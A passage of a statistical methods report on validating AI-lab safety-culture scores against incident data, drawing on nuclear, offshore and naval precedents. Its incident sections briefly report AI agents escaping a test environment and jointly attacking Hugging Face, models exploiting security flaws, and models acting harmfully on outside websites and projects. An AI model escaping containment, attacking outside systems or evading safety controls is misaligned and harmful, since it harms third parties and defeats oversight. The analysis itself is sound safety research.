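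The leave-one-out check shows that the claim depends on one company, lab I, but that is not a reason to delete that lab from the data. Lab I may be badly run and have a correspondingly bad incident record, in which case it is the most informative lab in the set. Or it may log its incidents unusually well and have a few disgruntled people who filled in the survey. Nine pairs of numbers are too few to tell which explanation is right, so the sensible next step is to investigate lab I itself.

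Lopsided outcomes like this are normal in safety data, even in much larger samples. In the nuclear survey, the average site had about six complaints to the regulator in 2010, but one site had 66. Based on the standard deviation that Morrow and colleagues give, that site accounts for about 80% of the variation in complaints across the 63 sites. The correlation between the overall culture score and complaints was -0.21 that year and -0.36 in 2011, when the highest count was 16.

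Payne and colleagues studied 62 chemical and manufacturing sites, which averaged 9 environmental near misses each in the year after the survey, with a standard deviation of 46. For both figures to be right, at least one site must have recorded about 240 or more. A correlation between survey scores and near misses therefore mostly reflects how the staff at that site happened to answer the survey.

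### Trying several scales, outcomes and time windows

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. An analyst who runs k independent tests on data with no real relations will get at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. Setting the six domain scores of the Future of Life Institute's Index against three outcomes makes 18 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%. (The domain scores overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

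The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 18 tests across nine labs, it raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.67 to about 0.86. Power against a true correlation of -0.30 then falls below 1%, so nine labs are too few to explore many scales.

Such tables are hard to interpret. One by Payne and colleagues correlates 12 survey questions with eight counts of environmental incidents. Seven of the 96 correlations are significant, and chance alone would produce about five. Four of the seven involve a single question, whether the site does "a good job of routine housekeeping", which also went with fewer fires. The housekeeping relation may well be real, but the table would look much the same if it were not.

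Multiple testing is less of a problem for the nuclear survey. More than 90 of its 220 correlations are significant, against about 11 expected by chance. The culture scores overlap heavily (the overall score has a correlation of 0.98 with management commitment), so these are not 90 separate findings, but an excess of that size is very hard to attribute to the number of tests.

Researchers also have to choose the period over which they count incidents. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, linked 7,467 survey answers from 42 worksites of a chemical manufacturer to more than 14,000 incident records. For each of four severity levels, they calculated incident rates over periods that increased in one-month steps, up to two years on either side of the survey. Climate scores predicted the more severe incidents for only three months. With a yearly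 count, the usual choice, climate would have appeared not to predict them at all.

This is plausible because climate changes and an old score goes out of date. Beus and colleagues had already found the same pattern across other studies, where longer counting periods went with weaker correlations. But if a researcher with nine labs tried all 24 periods and kept the best one, about one such search in four would produce a significant result even if culture had no effect and incidents in different months were independent.

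The three-month finding is useful to an AI study if the researchers use it to choose a three-month period beforehand. They should name one culture score, one outcome and one period in advance, and label every other analysis as exploratory.

### If the labs are the whole population

One objection to these calculations is that significance tests and confidence intervals are for samples, and the labs are not a sample. On this view, a study that covers every frontier developer finds the actual correlation among them, with no sampling error.

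Sociologists often work with data of this kind, which Berk et al. call an apparent population, a dataset that already contains every unit, so that nobody could collect more even in principle. A formula from survey statistics seems to support the reply. When a sample of n comes from a population of N, the standard error is multiplied by √((N − n) / (N − 1)). For nine labs out of nine, this factor is zero. For nine labs out of the sixteen on the three lists, it is 0.68, which would still narrow the interval by about a third.

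The reply is correct for a purely descriptive statement. "In 2026 the lower-scoring labs had more incidents" is true or false of those labs in that year, and needs no p-value. But predictive validity is a claim about incidents that have not happened yet. Berk and Freedman (2001) write in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* that researchers who study social phenomena typically want to generalise from their data to a larger context. Here the larger context is next year, including any lab that opens by then, and no study has observed it.

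Several kinds of uncertainty survive even when every lab is included:

- Incidents are partly luck. A lab that runs a constant risk of four incidents a year will often have two and sometimes seven.
- The culture score depends on who answered the survey, or on which experts did the grading.
- The labs change. Companies merge, drop out of the frontier or hire a new head of safety.

The nuclear survey covered nearly every American plant, but that did not remove the uncertainty in its correlations. The overall culture score's correlation with forced power losses was -0.11 in 2010 and -0.31 in 2011, and its correlation with staff injuries went from 0.01 to -0.25. Across all eleven performance measures, the average change was 0.14, about as much as chance would produce between two independent samples of 63. With nine labs, chance would produce changes nearly three times as large.

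A permutation test also makes sense when the labs studied are the only ones in the world, rather than a sample from a larger group. It calculates how often randomly reshuffling the labs' outcomes would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one observed.

### Thirteen North Sea installations

The closest precedent for a study of AI labs is probably the two-year survey of offshore oil and gas installations by Mearns and colleagues. It covered 13 installations a year, with 682 respondents in one year and 806 in the other, or 50 to 60 people per installation, slightly more than at the nuclear sites. Senior managers on eight installations each year also answered a questionnaire about their safety management practices. Mearns and colleagues tested a series of hypotheses linking climate and management practices to official accident statistics and to the proportion of respondents who reported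 having had an accident in the previous 12 months.

Thirteen companies and contractors funded the project with the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator. Besides validation, its aims included letting companies compare themselves with their peers and share good practice (Mearns, Whitaker and colleagues, 2003, *Factoring the Human into Safety: Translating Research into Practice*).

In the abstract of the main paper, Mearns and colleagues report that "certain safety climate scales" were associated with both outcomes, and that some management practices were associated with lower accident rates. In their review a decade later, Morrow and colleagues report that the study's correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and were much stronger in the first year than in the second. Readers could therefore count the same study as support for climate measures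 or as inconclusive, depending on which account they read.

Neither account gives the size of the correlations or explains why the two differ, but both may be right. Most authors would mention a correlation of -0.50 across 13 installations, even though it is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08). The word "certain" also implies that other scales did not show the association, and Morrow and colleagues may have been summarizing all of them. Anyone citing the study for either side should check its table of correlations first.

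Morrow and colleagues' result is also roughly what a real but modest effect would produce. With a true correlation of -0.30 and 13 installations, about 85% of estimates would be negative and only 17% would be significant. If there were no effect, half would be negative. Finding correlations in the expected direction on several scales is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scales from the same questionnaire tend to be correlated with each other.

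The self-reported accidents are an even weaker test, because they happened before the survey and the same people provided both the climate scores and the accident reports.

More promisingly, the University of Aberdeen's *Factoring the Human into Offshore Safety*, an announcement of the project's results, reports that the installations whose climate improved most also tended to improve on accidents and incidents. Comparing changes is better than comparing levels because it removes the effect of anything constant about an installation. But only nine installations took part in both years, so the correlation between changes would have had to reach 0.67 to be statistically significant. *Benchmarking Safety Climate in Hazardous Environments* (Mearns, Whitaker and Flin, 2001) examined those nine in more detail. It found that perceived management commitment and willingness to report accidents significantly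 predicted whether an individual worker had had an accident, but the sample for that analysis was hundreds of workers rather than nine installations.

The 2001 paper also offers a possible reason why the second year's correlations were weaker. Climate improved substantially, and the installations' profiles converged. When scores bunch together, a correlation shrinks even if each point of climate matters as much as before. If the spread of scores falls to a fraction u of what it was, and everything else stays the same, a correlation of r becomes:

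u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Halving the spread of scores weakens a correlation of -0.40 to -0.21. If AI labs copied one another's safety practices, their scores on any measure of those practices would be closer together, which would weaken correlations in the same way. However, the drop in the North Sea correlation may be due to chance. If the true correlation were -0.30 both times, two estimates from 13 installations would still differ by about 0.3 on average.

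## Choosing an outcome when severe events are rare

Severe events are the most important outcome to validate a culture measure against, but they are so rare that a study would have almost none to count. A study can instead count smaller failures, which are plentiful, though it then has to rely on what labs notice and choose to report.

### What a clean record still allows

Suppose nine labs go five years without a severe event, which makes 45 lab-years. If each lab has a yearly chance p of such an event, the chance of 45 clean lab-years is (1 − p)^45. The highest rate that fits the record at the usual 95% level is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

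(1 − p)^45 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) = 0.064

An approximation avoids the root. Taking logarithms of both sides gives 45 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/45, or 6.7%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the rate could still be as high as 3/n after n observations without an event.

A rate of 6.4% per lab per year would be high, since nine labs would then have a 45% chance of at least one severe event in any given year. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 lab-years without a severe event, or 33 years from nine labs.

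Even these figures are optimistic, because they weight every lab-year equally. The labs had far weaker models five years ago, so the early years are of little use for estimating today's risk. Counting only the latest year leaves nine lab-years, and the upper limit rises to 28%.

Clean records can't be used to compare labs either. If the five lowest-scored and four highest-scored labs all went five years without an event, the upper limits would be 11% for the low scorers and 14% for the high scorers. The high scorers look slightly worse only because there are fewer of them.

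### The first few catastrophes

A single catastrophe at the lowest-scored of the nine labs would not prove that the scores work. If culture made no difference and the labs were otherwise equally at risk, there would still be a one in nine chance that it happened at that lab.

Two catastrophes at the two lowest-scored labs would be stronger evidence. There are 36 possible pairs of labs, so that pair would come up by chance 1 time in 36, or 2.8%. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which the catastrophes happen at the two highest-scored labs, and this doubles the p-value to 5.6%. It would take a third catastrophe, at the third-lowest-scored lab, to bring the p-value below 5% (2/84, or 2.4%).

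Real events would rarely fall so neatly, so a proper study needs many more of them. Suppose the low-scoring half of the lab-years has twice the event rate of the high-scoring half. Two-thirds of all events will then fall in the low-scoring half, against one half if culture makes no difference. The number of events needed to tell these apart with 80% power is:

events = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.667 × 0.333)) / (0.667 − 0.5))² ≈ 68

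If each of nine labs has a 1% chance of a severe event per year, the industry would average 0.09 events a year, and 68 events would take about 750 years to accumulate. The table gives the same calculation for other hypothetical effects.

| Rate in the low-scoring half, relative to the other half | Events needed | Years, if each lab's rate averages 1% | Years, if it averages 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
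| 1.5 times | 194 | 2,150 | 215 |
| 2 times | 68 | 750 | 76 |
| 3 times | 29 | 320 | 32 |
| 10 times | 9 | 100 | 10 |

### Complete separation

Standard software also handles one or two events badly. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers normally use logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve for the probability p of an event at each culture score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

The program looks for the a and b that make the observed data most probable. Suppose the only severe event happens at Mistral, which has the lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's Index (0.33), and the curve crosses 50% halfway between Mistral's score and that of the next lab, DeepSeek (0.47). The probability of the data is then 0.41 with b = -10 and 0.998 with b = -100. A steeper curve always fits better, so b has no best value and its estimate keeps falling towards minus infinity.

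Complete separation occurs when a cut-off on the score perfectly divides the labs that had an event from those that didn't. With one event, this happens whenever the lab with the lowest or highest score had the event.

The output can then mislead in either direction. The Wald test divides b by its standard error, which grows even faster than b, so its p-value is typically close to 1. The likelihood ratio test, which compares the fit with and without the culture score, gives p = 0.012. Both p-values are wrong, because luck alone puts the event at one end or the other of the ranking 2 times in 9, or 22%. A researcher who relied on the likelihood ratio test would report a significant result every time that happened.

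In 1993 the statistician David Firth published a correction that keeps the estimate finite. Instead of maximising ln L, where L is the probability of the data, the program maximises

ln L + ½ × ln |I|

Here |I| measures how much information the data contain about a and b. As the curve gets very steep, every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1 and |I| shrinks towards zero, so the added term makes the fitted curve less steep.

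In a comparison of two groups, Firth's correction amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. Suppose two of the four lowest-scored labs have a severe event and none of the other five does. The raw odds are 2/2 and 0/5, so the odds ratio is infinite. With the correction, the odds are 2.5/2.5 and 0.5/5.5, and the ratio is 11. With only two events, this estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 325.

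### Naval squadrons and their mishaps

US naval aviation is one of the few industries with dozens of serious accidents that can be matched to culture scores. It had about 1.5 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2000s, compared with 0.2 in American commercial aviation. *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a squadron's answers to a safety climate survey predicted its later mishaps.

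They began with 23,442 survey responses from aircrew in 309 squadrons and kept the 12 of 61 questions whose answers varied enough to be useful. They then divided each squadron's history into intervals of up to 270 days and recorded whether each interval ended in a mishap. Class A mishaps destroyed an aircraft, killed or permanently disabled someone, or cost more than $1 million. Class B mishaps were less severe, costing at least $200,000 or putting three or more people in hospital. The main analysis had 531 intervals, 70 of which ended in a class A or B mishap, about as many events as the calculation above requires to detect a doubled rate.

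The researchers fitted eight logistic regressions to different sets of mishaps. The table shows three of them. The last column is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random interval that ended in a mishap than to a random one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Mishaps predicted | Number | Mishap rate in the riskiest tenth of intervals | Mishap rate in the safest tenth | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
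|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes A and B | 70 | 34% | 4% | 0.71 |
| Class A only | 29 | 15% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Class A, blamed partly on leadership | 8 | 12% | 0% | 0.83 |

These figures overstate how well the survey answers predict mishaps, because every model also included aircraft type, and fighter squadrons have more mishaps than squadrons flying large transports. Based on the mishap counts that O'Connor and colleagues give, aircraft type alone would rank about 62% of pairs correctly, so the survey answers raised the figure only from about 0.62 to 0.71.

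The 0.83 is probably an artefact. That model estimated four parameters from eight mishaps, and the researchers tested it on the same data they used to build it. They also had to leave out the fighter and large-transport squadrons, because groups with no mishaps of this kind cause a version of the separation problem. This removed more than half the intervals.

Only three of the 12 questions had any predictive value, and the strongest pointed the wrong way. It asked whether an aviator who persistently broke the rules would seriously jeopardise their career. In the quarter of intervals with the strongest agreement, 23% ended in a mishap, against 10% of the rest. A careless reader of such surveys would count agreement as a sign of good culture. The researchers suggest that these squadrons had a culture of blame, in which people hide their errors. That is plausible, but they thought of it after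 seeing the result. Squadrons with more dangerous missions might also enforce rules more strictly, and the study had no data on flight hours or missions with which to check. (The pattern does hold among fighter squadrons alone, at 26% against 11%, so aircraft type doesn't explain it.)

O'Connor and colleagues conclude that safety climate and mishaps are "at best, weakly related", and call attempts to link them largely futile. They recommend validating surveys against workers' own reports of how safely they behave. This would solve the shortage of events, but the same people would again supply both the survey score and the outcome, and someone who is happy at work may answer both sets of questions favourably.

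### Three major close calls

In the Norwegian study, Kvalheim and colleagues instead started from three major close calls and looked back at the installations' earlier climate scores. They found that only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year before its incident, and they call the results inconclusive.

Finding one of the three installations below average is about what chance would give. Even all three would hardly have been better evidence, since that would happen by luck about one time in eight. The design also can't show how often the survey would have raised a false alarm. About half of all installations score below average in any year, and nearly all of those get through the year without a major close call, so a manager who acted on every below-average score would be investigating about half the industry.

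### More events from the same nine labs

When severe events are rare, researchers usually count precursor events, the smaller and more frequent failures that could have led to a severe one. O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation*, reviewed 23 studies and found that most had not tried to check their questionnaires against safety performance. They note that accidents in commercial aviation are too rare for this, and suggest using the data that airlines already collect through voluntary reporting schemes and flight monitoring. Offshore researchers have used gas leaks as precursors.

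Precursors help by reducing counting noise. Suppose the true incident rates of the labs differ, with a standard deviation of half their average. If a lab has m incidents on average during the study, the share of the variation in the counts that reflects real differences between labs is:

reliability = 0.25 × m / (1 + 0.25 × m)

As with noise in the culture score, the observed correlation shrinks by the square root of this figure. The next table assumes nine labs and a true correlation of -0.30 between culture and the incident rate.

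| Incidents per lab, on average | Reliability of the counts | Correlation that would show up | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | -0.13 | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | -0.21 | 8% |
| 40 | 91% | -0.29 | 11% |
| 400 | 99% | -0.30 | 12% |

If severe events occur at a rate of 1% a year, five years of data give an average of 0.05 events per lab, and the reliability of that count is about 1%. Precursor incidents are therefore a much better outcome. But with nine labs, power cannot exceed 12% even if the outcome is measured perfectly. Beyond about 40 incidents per lab, counting more adds very little to comparisons between labs.

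The formula assumes that incidents occur independently, and AI incidents may not. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brandon Pho reported in Mission Local that around 1,200 agents found a message board that the agents were using, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The public AI Incident Database lists the case as one incident with 12 reports. A study could count it as one incident, 700 incidents or one per affected organisation, and the choice could change which lab has the worst record. Counting by common cause seems most sensible, and researchers should set that rule before they see the data.

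### Whether precursors lead to severe events

A precursor is useful as an outcome only if it has something to do with catastrophe. If culture affects severe events only through the precursors, then:

correlation of culture with severe events = (correlation of culture with precursors) × (correlation of precursors with severe events)

If, hypothetically, a safety culture measure has a correlation of -0.30 with precursors, and precursors have a correlation of 0.30 with severe events, the implied correlation between the measure and severe events is their product, -0.09. Detecting that directly would take nearly a thousand labs. A measure can therefore predict minor incidents reasonably well but barely predict catastrophes.

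The link between a more common outcome and severe events can't be estimated for AI, because there are no severe events to estimate it from, so it has to be argued from mechanism. In offshore oil the argument is easy, since a gas explosion needs a gas leak. The AI equivalent would be failures that form a step in some plausible catastrophe, such as an agent getting out of its test environment or an outsider gaining access to a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model). Rude or inaccurate chatbot answers are far more common, but it is much harder to describe how they would lead to mass casualties.

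The Hugging Face case offers some support for counting escapes, because smaller failures of the same kind preceded the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. But people searched for those signs because the breach had happened, and nobody has published a count of similar signs, at OpenAI or elsewhere, that were not followed by a serious incident.

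Norway's Risk Level project is a strong example of a precursor system. Since 2000, it has collected reports, some mandatory and some voluntary, on all the country's petroleum activities. It covers major accident precursors, the condition of safety barriers and safety climate, among other things (Vinnem 2025, *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*). *Major hazard risk indicators for monitoring of trends* explains that the statistical side of the method assesses major accident risk by combining near misses with barrier performance and the results of risk assessments. Counting barrier failures is a good idea for AI labs too, because a monitor found switched off is a safety failure even if no model misbehaved while it was off.

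### Labs that look harder report more

The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened, multiplied by the share the lab noticed and the share of those it disclosed. Good safety culture should reduce incidents but increase both shares. If a one-point increase in a culture score cuts actual incidents by 20% but raises the share that is both noticed and disclosed by 40%, recorded incidents rise by 12% (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12), and using them as the outcome would make good culture look harmful.

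Here is a hypothetical pair of labs:

| | Incidents that happened | Share noticed and disclosed | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Careless lab | 40 | 20% | 8 |

Two disclosures from October 2026 show how this could arise. Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use. That month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also published an investigation of one of its own tests, in which an Anthropic model had behaved harmfully towards a real software project. Both incidents add to Anthropic's record, but a lab that never checked its logs, or never let an outside body test its models, would have had nothing to disclose. A researcher would also have to decide whether an incident during a government's test should count as the developer's.

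The Index's record of incidents can be used to try this out. Its evidence sheet describes five cases involving OpenAI's products, two each for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and one for each of the other five companies, not counting four lawsuits settled along with one of the Google cases. Across the nine companies, these counts have a correlation of about +0.6 with the overall Index score, so better-graded companies tend to have more recorded cases. The correlation is not statistically significant, and it surely arises partly because far more people use ChatGPT than Mistral's models. It also arises partly because some companies' incidents are more visible than others'. The Index lists a hacking campaign by misusers of Anthropic's tools that Anthropic itself detected and disclosed. At DeepSeek, outside researchers found an open database with more than a million records, and the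 company never replied to them.

Counting only serious accidents partly addresses underreporting, because they are harder to hide. O'Connor and colleagues dropped the navy's 606 class C mishaps from their analysis because reporting became less rigorous as severity fell. The central trade-off in choosing an outcome is that a lower severity threshold gives more events but makes the count depend more on how rigorously people report them.

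Outcomes that do not rely on the lab's candour avoid some reporting bias. One option is to count only incidents that affected someone outside the company, since the victim can report them too. For example, Arnold and Llerena note that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Where labs agree, a better option is for an outside body to run the same tests with the same effort on every lab and count the failures.

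### What mandatory reporting has produced

Legal reporting duties could in principle make incident data comparable across labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the National Law Review, these include unauthorised access to model weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California Assembly defines as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

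These thresholds are set near the level of severe events, and the largest known case fell below them. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

The reports that do arrive will be of limited use for validation. Developers can submit them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state must begin publishing annual summaries by 1 January 2027, but the National Law Review notes that these will be anonymised. A researcher could learn that the state recorded five incidents without knowing which labs had them, and so could not correlate incidents with culture scores. In the EU, the AI Act also requires developers of the most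 capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but as of early December 2026 no public count by company appears to exist.

The rules are also likely to change during any study that starts now. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing the Californian law, that the state needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked for a stronger law after the July attack. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A lower reporting threshold would raise the number of recorded incidents even if the labs became no more dangerous, so a study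 spanning the change would have to analyse the periods before and after it separately.

Enforcement may also affect incident counts. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes the state's attorney general demanding more information from OpenAI as the company revealed further incidents. The subpoena may be justified, but other labs will have noticed that legal trouble followed disclosure, so some may disclose less.

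### When the score already contains the outcome

A culture measure may already include the incidents that a study uses as its outcome. The July 2026 edition of the Index added a "Major Safety Incidents & Response" indicator to its current harms domain. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. If a researcher correlates the Index score with incidents from the same period, each incident counts twice, once as a reason for a low grade and once as the outcome the grade is supposed to predict.

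The overlap is large enough to affect how companies compare. The institute says that documented harms pulled down the grades of companies that did well on safety benchmarks. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexualised images, including of minors. The published letter grades allow a rough estimate of the overall score without the current harms domain. On that estimate, xAI's score is between 0.64 and 0.78, level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud at about 0.7. With current harms included, xAI is more than 0.2 points behind both.

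A simple model shows how much correlation this can create. Suppose the six domains are independent and equally spread out, five of them have no relation to incidents, and the current harms domain has a correlation of -0.8 with incidents because it is partly made of them. The overall score would then have a correlation of -0.8 / √6 = -0.33 with incidents, slightly stronger than the effect that other industries have led researchers to expect from a real culture measure. (The Index's real domains overlap, which would weaken the artificial correlation somewhat.)

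Counting only incidents after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, removes the double counting but leaves another problem. Labs that had many incidents before June will probably have many afterwards, for reasons that may have nothing to do with culture. A score that includes past incidents will then predict future ones, just as a driver's past claims predict later claims. That prediction might be useful to an insurer, but it does not validate the score as a measure of culture.

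The simplest protection is to leave the whole current harms domain out of the score, since the institute publishes no grades for single indicators. The governance domain is harder to deal with because its indicator on reporting culture depends partly on past incidents, such as alleged retaliation against staff. A study that keeps this domain should not use whistleblower complaints as its outcome. It should also report how well each lab's previous incident count predicts its next one, because a culture score adds nothing if it predicts no better than that count.

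## Separating culture from lab size and resources

A lab's past incident count partly reflects its size, and its culture score may too. Rich labs can afford more safety staff and better paperwork, which raise the score. They also have more users and more capable models, so more can go wrong. A factor that affects both the culture score and the outcome, as size may, is called a confounder. It can produce a correlation between them when culture has no effect on the outcome, or hide one when culture does have an effect.

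### How money affects the score and the incidents

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers look for several practices that cost money, such as bug bounties, outside testing before a model's release and support for external safety researchers. Google DeepMind told the institute it pays its outside testers, and OpenAI said it gives them free credits for using its models. A lab with conscientious staff but little money would score lower on these indicators than it should for its culture.

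Money brings a lab more users, more capable models and more attention from journalists and lawyers, all of which raise the number of recorded incidents. But it also pays for security and monitoring staff, who may lower the number of incidents per user.

The direction of the distortion therefore depends on which outcome is measured. If rich labs have higher culture scores and more incidents, resources raise the correlation between score and incidents, and good culture looks useless or harmful. If they have higher scores and fewer incidents per user, resources lower the correlation, and the score looks protective even if culture does nothing.

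### Who answered the Index's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, were also the five top scorers. They averaged 1.83 points, against 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. If answering were unrelated to score, the chance of the five respondents also being the top five would be 1 in 126.

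Part of the link is built in, because answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add 4.0 / 60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. That is small compared with a gap of 1.25 points, but Z.ai is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so Z.ai could have come fifth solely because of the credit for answering.

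The answers probably matter more as evidence for other indicators. The survey asks about whistleblowing, outside testing, the company's internal use of its models and its safety teams. For example, the institute's evidence sheet describes Anthropic's safety framework as substantially implemented, citing the company's own survey response. The institute says it can't independently verify such claims.

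Companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer, in which case answering is a sign of good culture. xAI answered the previous edition's survey but not this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. It may have lost points because reviewers had less evidence, or it may have stopped answering because its practices had worsened. Its failing grade for current harms, which rests largely on public evidence, suggests that the missing survey answers don't fully explain its low rank.

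Money doesn't fully explain who answered, since Alibaba is very large and Z.ai is much smaller. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says the Index penalises developers that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Mistral has an interest in saying this, but it may be right, in which case release policy would be another confounder.

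### How closely the scores track size

No public source gives comparable size figures for all nine companies. *AI companies*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, leaves out Alibaba for lack of data. Its funding records focus on AI-only companies, so they are of little use for Google or Meta. Its staff count for Google covers only the main AI division, while its count for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. User figures are weekly for some products and monthly for others, and Epoch AI notes that the two can't be converted into each other.

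Computing power is the best available measure of a lab's size and resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of the largest developers were using in December 2025, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The table lists these estimates alongside the Index scores and the number of incidents described in the Index's evidence sheet.

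| Company | Index score | Thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Incidents | Incidents per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 615 | 551–700 | 1 | 1.6 |

The correlation between score and computing power is 0.76, with a 95% interval from -0.37 to 0.98. Without xAI, which ranks last on both, the correlation falls to 0.41.

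A cruder comparison covers all nine companies. The five that Epoch AI selected as among the world's largest developers average 1.78 on the Index, and the other four average 0.64. If membership of Epoch's group is used as a yes-or-no measure of size, its correlation with the score is 0.71, with an interval of very roughly 0.10 to 0.93. The revenue data fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. All three Chinese companies in the Index score below 0.9.

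The Index therefore probably has a strong link to lab size, though nobody can say how strong. A staff survey might be less closely tied to a lab's resources, since employees can find their managers careless at a rich company as easily as at a poor one.

### Removing resources from the correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely culture and incidents would move together among labs with equal resources. With rCO for the correlation between culture and the outcome, rCR for culture and resources, and rOR for resources and the outcome:

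partial correlation = (rCO − rCR × rOR) / √((1 − rCR²) × (1 − rOR²))

Suppose, hypothetically, that the outcome is incidents per user, that culture has a correlation of -0.50 with it, and that culture and resources have a correlation of 0.80. If resources have a correlation of -0.60 with incidents per user:

(−0.50 + 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = −0.02 / 0.48 = −0.04

If resources have a correlation of -0.40 with incidents per user:

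(−0.50 + 0.32) / √(0.36 × 0.84) = −0.18 / 0.55 = −0.33

These results support opposite conclusions. In the first, resources have a correlation of −0.60 with incidents. If only resources affected incidents, culture would have a correlation of 0.80 × −0.60 = −0.48 with them, close to the observed −0.50, which would suggest that culture has almost no effect. In the second, resources have a correlation of −0.40 with incidents. If only culture affected incidents, resources would have a correlation of 0.80 × −0.50 = −0.40 with them, exactly as observed, which would suggest that resources have no effect except through their link with culture.

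The result depends on whether one correlation is -0.60 or -0.40, and nine labs are far too few to tell which. If a study of nine labs found -0.50, halfway between them, the 95% interval would run from -0.87 to 0.25. Distinguishing a true -0.60 from -0.40 with 80% power would take about 111 labs. The intervals for the adjusted correlations are also wide, running from -0.73 to 0.68 for the estimate of -0.04 and from -0.84 to 0.49 for the estimate of -0.33.

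Adjustment can also reveal an effect that size had hidden. Suppose the outcome is the raw number of incidents, which has a correlation of +0.40 with resources and +0.10 with culture, and that culture and resources have a correlation of +0.80. The partial correlation between culture and incidents, controlling for resources, is −0.22 / 0.55 = −0.40. Among labs with similar resources, a stronger culture therefore goes with fewer incidents, even though the raw correlation suggests that culture doesn't help.

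Across the five labs in the table, Index scores have a correlation of +0.59 with incident counts, almost the same as across all nine companies. Computing power has a correlation of +0.80 with the counts, and adjusting for it reduces the correlation between score and incidents to -0.06. Size could therefore account for the whole correlation. But the 95% interval around -0.06 runs from -0.97 to 0.96, which excludes almost no possible value, and the score already takes incidents into account.

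Controlling for resources removes only part of their influence if they are measured inaccurately. Epoch's interval for Google DeepMind's computing power runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and computing power is only one kind of resource. In the example where culture has almost no effect, a resource measure with a reliability of 0.70 would give an adjusted correlation of about -0.26 instead of -0.04. A researcher who had controlled for resources would still credit culture with a modest effect.

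### What each control costs

Controlling for something closely related to culture leaves little variation in culture to learn from. The variance of the estimated effect of culture goes up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − rCR²) = 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.8

The standard error rises by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 2.8, so a study would need 2.8 times as many labs to regain the lost precision. A control that explains some of the variation in incidents also removes noise, which recovers a little of that precision. In the example with a correlation of -0.60 between resources and incidents, the variance rises by a net factor of about 2.4.

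Each control also uses up a degree of freedom, one of the independent pieces of information left for estimating the error. A regression on nine labs estimates an intercept, a coefficient for culture and a coefficient for each control.

| Controls | Degrees of freedom left | Smallest significant partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 |
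| 4 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 |
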